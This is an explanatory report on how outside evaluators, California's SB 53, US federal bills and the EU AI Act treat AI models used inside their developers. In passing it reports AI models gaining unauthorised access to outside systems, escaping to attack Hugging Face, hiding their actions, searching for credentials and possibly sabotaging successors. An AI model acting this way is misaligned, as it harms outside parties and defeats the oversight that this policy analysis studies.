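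The companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves. METR noted these changes only if it considered the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting evidence was removed without a note. METR challenged relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

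These choices are understandable because METR needs companies to let it return. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. But without comparisons, a company with poor monitoring faces little public pressure to catch up with its rivals.

METR stands by its conclusions. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the public report. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish.

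### Anthropic's later terms for evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving this access.

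The team has six members. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says they have company hardware and office space and can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions.

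Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before these terms existed, so the review shows how much changed.

| | Four-company pilot | October misalignment review | Anthropic's later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | The strongest internal models and selected confidential information | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal tools and systems, almost as Anthropic's own risk team sees them |
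| Could a company stop publication? | No, but it could withdraw earlier | Yes, though Anthropic did not | No |
| Redactions | Allowed; METR noted only the most relevant | Allowed; Anthropic made none | Allowed; METR may say so and state whether its findings depended on them |

The larger team can look for evidence that a company did not think to include in its report. Preparing evidence for outsiders can also reveal incidents that the company missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the company's own search had missed. It contained a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to a real outside system. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious.

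Publication remains the weaker part of the arrangement. METR's acceleration estimate appeared three weeks after the announcement, with most of its best evidence redacted. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators were competent. Competitors could learn which precautions work, which they find hard to share privately. Publishing a verdict without the evidence provides much less of these benefits, even if the company had no say in the verdict.

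### Who can check the evaluators' independence

The new terms do not satisfy critics who want an evaluator with legal authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

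Gyges wrote a month before the October announcement. Anthropic is less able to suppress a critical report now that it has lost its veto, but it can still end the arrangement. Ending it publicly would at least embarrass the company, unlike a silent exit from the pilot.

Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is paid. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. Its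 *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Whether a second round has begun

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, and 80,000 Hours said in May that the second round would include any company willing to take part. It is unclear whether that round has begun. METR has since investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI and estimated acceleration at Anthropic, but neither project assessed all four companies. METR's November capability tests used public models, so the results cannot show what the companies' strongest internal agents could do.

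A second round would also have to deal with unequal access. Unless Google, Meta and OpenAI offer terms like Anthropic's, METR will be able to find more faults at Anthropic because it can look more closely there, and a careless reader might conclude that Anthropic is the most dangerous of the four companies.

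## California's SB 53 and the 2026 bills in Congress

METR can examine a company's internal models only while the company allows it, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to address internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Act relies mainly on disclosure. Companies must explain how they manage catastrophic risk and then follow the practices they describe. The Act sets no safety standard of its own and does not require anyone to get the state's permission to use a model.

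### Whom the Act covers and which risks count

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties concerning internal use apply only to large developers.

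The Act can therefore cover a company before it has a finished model. A research assistant built by further training a large general model also counts. A narrow system that only designs chip layouts would not count, however useful it is for AI research.

The Act uses "deploy" only for making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This excludes a company's own use, so the legislature had to address that in separate provisions.

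A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
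- evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk can arise from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it, so a model that never leaves the company can pose that risk.

SB 53's list of events does not include faster research. A company whose models doubled its pace of progress would have to address the acceleration only if it made one of the listed events more likely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the Act, accordingly treats the full automation of AI research as a problem California still has to respond to.

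### What companies must publish

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles ten subjects. Three of them bear directly on internal models:

- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering, including by insiders
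- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The Act does not define "extensively", just as METR's essay did not define "widespread". A company could let 60 researchers use a new model to build its successor and decide that this was not extensive use. But the duty to manage internal risk applies however limited the use is, so the company would still have to explain in its framework how it manages the risk from those researchers' use.

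Each company decides what to promise in its framework. A clear description of weak precautions could satisfy the Act, while a company that makes detailed promises could be penalised for breaking them, so companies have a reason to promise little. But the Act can also make previously voluntary commitments enforceable. If Google includes its rule that high-risk internal deployments need an approved safety case, California can penalise it for deploying without one.

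Companies can also change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken its rules for internal use and work under the new ones for up to a month before the public found out. The Act would permit a change like Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy if the company explained it in time.

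Large developers must also publish a report on each new model's risks, but only when they deploy the model.

| Duty of a large developer | What sets it off | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Qualifying as a large developer; then a yearly review | The public, with redactions |
| Report on a model | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions |
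| Summary of internal-use risk | The calendar | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

### The three-monthly summary

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office in writing, and the Act does not require the Office to approve the change.

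The Act requires a company to summarise "any" assessments it has made but sets no minimum number or method, so a company that made none would have nothing to send. It might still be in breach, because its framework must describe how it assesses internal risk, and it must comply with that framework.

A quarterly schedule can also miss the period that most needs attention. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely for 42 days before the company announced it. If a company files every 91 days, a 42-day period starting on a random day has about a 46% chance (42 / 91) of including a filing. The Act calls for written updates "as appropriate" but does not specifically require one when staff begin using a much stronger model.

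Even so, this is the only duty in the Act that regularly gives a government information about internal models before a release or an accident. Companies have a further reason to report honestly because the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Which incidents a company must report

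A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
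- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The Office's reporting system must record whether an incident was associated with internal use. Over time, these records could show how much of the danger arises before release, but only for events serious enough to qualify as incidents.

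Most of the incidents Anthropic recorded with Mythos Preview would probably not count as reportable under SB 53. The model that shut down other people's test runs was reckless, but it hurt nobody and there is no sign that it deceived anyone. The early versions that searched for withheld credentials, and in rare cases tried to hide their actions, come closer, but Anthropic could still argue that this behaviour did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are therefore unlikely to give the state much warning from small failures, even though companies have mostly learned about their models' faults from such failures.

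A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is less than 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

Outsiders can see little of how a company uses its models internally, so employees may be the most likely source of evidence that it has broken the rules. The Act protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting. These protections do not cover an engineer who only uses the model and notices that nobody is checking its work, though California's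 general whistleblower law still applies.

### How internal-use assessments became confidential

The bill originally required more public disclosure. In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented it as a public transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. On 5 September, about a week before the legislative session ended, amendments removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with the confidential summaries.

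The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains that a series of changes had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those causing actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill, while business groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

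The legislature says the assessments are confidential because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a reasonable concern for any account of a company's monitoring. Confidentiality may also encourage frankness, because a company that expects its rivals and the press to read every assessment has reason to write fewer and word them cautiously.

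But the Act already lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. The legislature could have applied the same rule to internal-use assessments. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered internal models and had both public and private versions, shows this is feasible.

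Because the summaries are confidential, much depends on the Office, but the Act gives it few instructions. The Office must review incident reports from developers, but the Act does not expressly require it to review the summaries. It may forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the provision that allows this does not mention the summaries. The anonymised public statistics on incidents do not have to cover the summaries either. In the worst case, a company could accurately describe a serious risk to a few officials who had no duty to act on it and no clear authority to do so.

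In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects more broadly that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders can at least compare a company's claims about a released model with the product, but they cannot read its claims about internal models.

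A compromise would be to keep the details confidential but publish the filing dates, the number of models covered and the overall level of risk. This would give an attacker little help and let the public see whether a company's estimate of its own risk was rising.

### The first year

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers can submit incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk. There is no public record of which companies have submitted summaries. The first annual report on incidents is due in January 2027.

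The first public test of SB 53 was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026. The models involved were unreleased and the victim was outside the company, which is the kind of danger that rules for internal use are meant to address. Yet California said the incident did not meet the Act's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definitions make this understandable. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the only category that could have applied was deception, which counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Ziosi describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence for better policy later, but in this case the companies produced the most useful evidence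 voluntarily.

OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the Act, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing a company's own controls.

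This would have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face. However, the proposed definition of a serious incident requires harm to a third party. A model that quietly corrupted its successor's training data would not meet it, because at first only the developer would be harmed. The cybersecurity requirement might make such sabotage harder but would not oblige the company to report it.

Wiener argues that Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required independent audits, as well as safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely. Its duties would therefore have started earlier than most of those in SB 53. No one can know whether an audit would have found the weakness that let OpenAI's models escape.

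In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Later that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic and examining the Hugging Face attack (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). No lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December. If the attack was not reportable, a lawsuit would be difficult to base on the attack itself, but Bonta could still ask whether OpenAI had complied with its own framework.

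AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, like SB 53, combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It is unclear whether the RAISE Act covers internal use. Its similarity to SB 53 does not show that it does, because a law can require a safety framework without requiring it to address models that only the developer uses.

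### What would trigger the federal proposals

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three from Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what would trigger these powers and duties.

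| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main triggers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, since revised | The developer's size and how advanced its models are |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal use or release; the regulator could also limit the pace of progress |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers | Periodic evaluations; an imminent risk of catastrophe |

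The original FRONTIER Act would have applied stricter rules to larger developers, including audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Because these duties depend on the developer, they can apply before a model is released, so a continuing assessment could include internal models. But Hashim and colleagues mention tests before internal deployment only in connection with the SAFE AI Act. They describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

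Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose introduction Targeted News Service recorded on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a strong power, but it would apply only at release. A company that was refused approval might keep using the model for its own research, and one that never planned to sell the model would not need to apply. Unless another provision covers internal use, strict licensing of releases could give companies more reason to keep their strongest models in-house.

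Hashim and colleagues describe only one of the three, the SAFE AI Act, as providing for tests of models before internal deployment. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and examine models before staff or customers used them. This resembles Anthropic's 24-hour check, except that someone other than the developer would run the tests. As with Apollo Research's proposal, someone would have to specify which updates to a model need a new test, though on-site evaluators could at least see the updates happening.

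The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, limit how fast capabilities grow or how much companies put into developing frontier models. CAISI could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce because nobody can yet measure growth precisely. Suppose an ordinary year brings a 9-fold gain and the regulator caps the yearly gain at 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the ordinary pace (9^1.5 = 27). METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. Those estimates correspond to yearly gains of 11-fold to 585-fold, so the choice of method would determine whether the company had broken the law. A limit on inputs, such as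 the chips a company uses for experiments, would be much easier to check, but it would restrain progress less predictably because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law. A company working at twice its old pace would make three years of ordinary progress in that time. But the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as reserved for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

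Anthropic's draft relies on a similar idea. Independent evaluators would examine a company and its models on a regular schedule. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), if they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The government could block a model's use as well as its release, which suggests that an internal model would not be exempt.

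Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold for blocking a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the same figures that SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk: more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. But SB 53 calls for companies to manage foreseeable and material risks, while Anthropic's draft would let the government intervene only if the risk was also imminent. If a model sabotaged a successor that could cause a disaster a year later, the danger would be foreseeable but arguably not imminent. By the time the danger became imminent, the company might have trained several more models on the corrupted work.

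A high threshold protects companies from officials who might block a useful model on weak evidence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft goes too far in protecting companies and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies".

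Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, whereas the three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If a federal law overrode SB 53's framework and summary requirements without replacing them, companies would have fewer duties covering their internal models than they do now.

None of the proposals had become law by 4 December. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking for comments on its text, and any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. The White House was moving faster and had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

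## The EU AI Act and models used only by their developer

Unlike California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not explicitly mention internal use. Whether it covers a model used only by its developer therefore depends on how several definitions interact. If it does, European officials have stronger powers than California's, because they can demand access to the model and order its developer to reduce the risks.

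### The definitions that decide the question

The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with other parts such as an interface and tools. It applies to a company that does any of the following in the EU:

- places an AI system on the market
- puts an AI system into service
- places a general-purpose AI model on the market.

Under the Act, placing something on the market means making it available there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a company that gives a new coding agent to its staff in Paris seems to put a system into service. But most of the duties for systems concern uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and writing code is not listed.

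The Act's most important rules for frontier AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties depend on the model being placed on the market, and the Act has no category for putting a model into service.

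Three provisions of the Act exempt some research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before it reaches the market or goes into service. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

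Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, addresses internal use more directly. The text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* makes these points, in this order:

1. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
2. The duties do not apply to a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
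3. Models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".
4. The definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

### The case that the Act covers internal use

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers most internal use, although the question remains open. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work in a company, so staff normally use it as part of a system. Giving that system to staff in the EU puts it into service, and under Recital 97 the model inside it then counts as placed on the market.

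Pistillo adds that excluding these models would be odd, because the Act could then apply to a system built on a narrow in-house model but not to one built on a general-purpose model, which could do far more harm.

Pistillo argues that the research exemption would rarely help a frontier company, because the Act treats product-oriented research differently from scientific research. To find the boundary between the two, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Under REACH, product-oriented research can run at full production scale. By analogy, training a deliberately flawed model to study its faults would be scientific, while finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is an imperfect test, since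 research at the Large Hadron Collider is scientific despite its enormous scale.

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, counts at least some internal use as placing a model on the market. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of using a model for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". An earlier set of answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), goes further and says the exception for internal processes does not apply to any model with systemic risk. That reading would cover nearly every frontier model that European staff use in a working tool.

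Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

### The case that it does not

The narrow reading gives "market" its ordinary meaning, so a company has not placed a model on the market if nobody outside the company can obtain it. The legislature wrote "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models, presumably on purpose. As long as staff use the model only for development, it also falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model. The word "always" in Recital 97 would then not cover it, because a model outside that definition cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

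Another argument for this reading is that the rule treating some internal use as placing a model on the market comes from a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

But the same recital counts against the narrow reading. It exempts internal processes that are not essential to a product, and that exception would be pointless if the Act never covered internal use. The broad reading is therefore stronger for a model that a company relies on every day. It is weaker for a model that staff use only in development, because the definition excludes some such models.

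Pistillo tests the narrow reading and finds it unpersuasive. Kwon and Casper largely follow Pistillo but consider the key boundaries untested. The narrow reading would benefit companies with strong unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns these companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

Even the broad reading requires a connection to the EU. If every user is in San Francisco, the company has not put the system into service for its own use in the EU. Pistillo points to another provision, which covers foreign systems if people use their output in the EU, for example when a company sends research results to European colleagues. But that provision refers to systems, not models. A company might therefore avoid the duties for models by keeping its best research model out of its European offices.

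### One company under both readings

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and builds it into a coding agent for 300 engineers, 40 of them in Dublin. The company never releases this model. The engineers use the agent only to write training code for another model, which the company will sell in the EU.

| Question | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company put a system into service? | Yes, for the Dublin engineers | Perhaps, but this does not decide the model's status |
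| Has it placed the coding model on the market? | Yes, as part of that system | No, because nobody else can obtain it |
| Does a research exclusion apply? | No, because the work serves a product | Yes, because staff use the model only for development |
| Does the exception for internal processes apply? | No: the model has systemic risk, and its work is probably essential to the product | Yes, if the exception is needed at all |
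| Which models must meet the Act's duties? | Both | Only the one for sale |

The company could argue that the coding model is not essential because engineers could write the code themselves. That argument was more plausible when AI wrote a small part of a company's code. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 90% of the code, doing without the model would badly disrupt work on the next product.

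The two readings also differ on whether and when the Commission would learn of the coding model. The narrow reading requires no notice. Under the broad reading, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 operations, and should estimate this before the main training run starts. If that run lasts 100 days at a steady rate, it passes the threshold on day 20, but the Commission could know about the model before the run starts.

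The dispute matters less if the company sells another version of the same model. The European Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as a single model, whose lifecycle begins when that run starts. A helpful-only version for researchers would therefore be part of the same regulated model as the version on sale. The hardest case is a model like the one in the example, which comes from its own training run and never reaches a customer.

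### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. Under this chapter, a company that signs the Code agrees to:

- write a framework explaining how it assesses and manages systemic risks
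- assess each model throughout its life, including when it gets more computing power or new tools
- go on developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable
- give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a detailed Model Report when it places a model on the market, and update the report after material changes
- report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life.

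The chapter covers internal use because its definition of using a model includes use "by the Signatory or other actors". The Model Report must also describe any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk.

But the Code sets no level of automation at which a company must stop or add particular safeguards. Each company defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable. A company could therefore use a threshold like Anthropic's doubling of progress or OpenAI's fivefold speedup. Kwon and Casper worry that a company might treat internal use as low-risk and needing fewer safeguards.

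The Code also cannot bring a model within the scope of the Act. If internal use does not count as placing a model on the market, the AI Office receives the company's general framework and reports of serious incidents, but no detailed report on that model. If internal use does count, the detailed report is due when that use begins, which for a model like Claude Mythos Preview could be six weeks before any announcement.

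Even under the narrow reading, the Model Report must outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. In the example, the report on the product could therefore reveal that an unreleased model was writing the product's training code, though not how capable or trustworthy the unreleased model was.

### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. However, the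 AI Office has few people for the technical work, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, reports that the office asked how companies prevent theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The question about theft is relevant to unreleased models, but none of the three specifically addresses internal use.

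OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July would have been an obvious occasion to clarify the rules. Andrš notes that, by OpenAI's account, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. California decided that the incident was not reportable under SB 53. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it was reportable under the EU AI Act, although future incidents may not be. Yet according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

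The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. In October it also published guidance on another part of the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a company should divide four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Dividing them could ease the conflict of interest when research leaders approve a model for their own teams, but it does not settle whether the Act covers the model.

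### How European and American rules compare

Kwon and Casper's January 2026 study compares the EU rules with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which two senators introduced in September 2025. They find that New York's law covers internal use, in nearly the same words as California's.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | When must the company reassess or report? | What do officials see? |
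|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Probably, apart from scientific research | After a material change, as the company judges it | A general framework and serious incidents; detailed reports for models on the market |
| California | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | Every quarter | Confidential summaries; incidents within 15 days |
| New York | As in California, for models with a link to the state | Every quarter | Summaries, a register of developers, and incidents within 72 hours |
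| AIREA (proposed) | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on noncompliant deployment covers only release | The government updates its plan yearly | Code, training data and weights, on request |

The study identifies three gaps. Some rules, including the European definitions, leave the status of internal models unclear. Others assume that a product changes little between assessments. Regulators also often cannot find out which internal models exist.

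The EU's approach to reassessing models as they change is more flexible than a fixed schedule, but it relies on the company to judge which changes are material. Suppose a company ignores any improvement below 5% and then makes 24 successive improvements of 3% each. The model ends up about twice as capable (1.03^24 ≈ 2.03) without a new assessment. The company could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it assessed. The Code's wording suggests this approach, since the test is whether the previous safety justification still holds, but no outsider routinely checks the company's conclusion.

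The information gap is clearest in AIREA. Officials could demand a model's weights only from a company they already knew to be covered, but they might need the weights or similar information to determine whether it was covered. New York's register lists the companies but not their models. The EU's early notification rule could identify both, provided that it applies to models the company does not intend to sell.

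Kwon and Casper weigh several remedies without endorsing any one of them:

- *Define coverage by function.* Duties would begin when a company relies on a model for important work or gives it sensitive access. This targets the danger well, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the model's work.
- *Set a limit on computing power for internal use.* Officials could check this more easily, but a model needs very little computing power to make one harmful change to training code.
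- *Reassess after particular events.* New abilities, new uses or repeated incidents would trigger an assessment. Companies might train models to pass the tests, and officials would have to keep the list current.
- *Require continuous records and inspections.* This suits models that change every week, but it costs more and needs expert inspectors.
- *Expand confidential reports.* Companies would submit the underlying test data as well as summaries, and the government would need secure facilities and qualified staff to use them.

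All of these need credible penalties. One option in the study is to stop a company from releasing products until its internal models comply. This would give regulators leverage even when a model never reaches the market, but only if they discover the violation.

### Should research be exempt?

The Act exempts research to protect scientific freedom and innovation. Researchers try many ideas that never become products, and documenting each one would take time and could discourage useful experiments, including those on safety. Kwon and Casper accept that badly written rules could have this effect. Pistillo adds, as another reason for leniency, that accidents under controlled conditions probably do less harm.

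Many internal models do not work under such conditions. A coding agent may be part of a research programme, but if it can change the training code of the next product, its mistakes can reach every customer.

Kwon and Casper respond to concerns about cost by arguing that companies already have safety and security measures for the models they sell and could apply them to comparable internal models. This works well for security and incident reporting, but less well for helpful-only models, which lack some of the safeguards in customers' versions and would need limits on access and close monitoring instead.

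An exemption based on purpose is also hard to apply, since a study of how a model works may lead to a better training method a year later. Legislators could instead exempt a model as long as it cannot change code, data or systems outside its own experiment. Researchers would keep their freedom while accidents are easiest to contain, and the company's access logs would show when the exemption ended.
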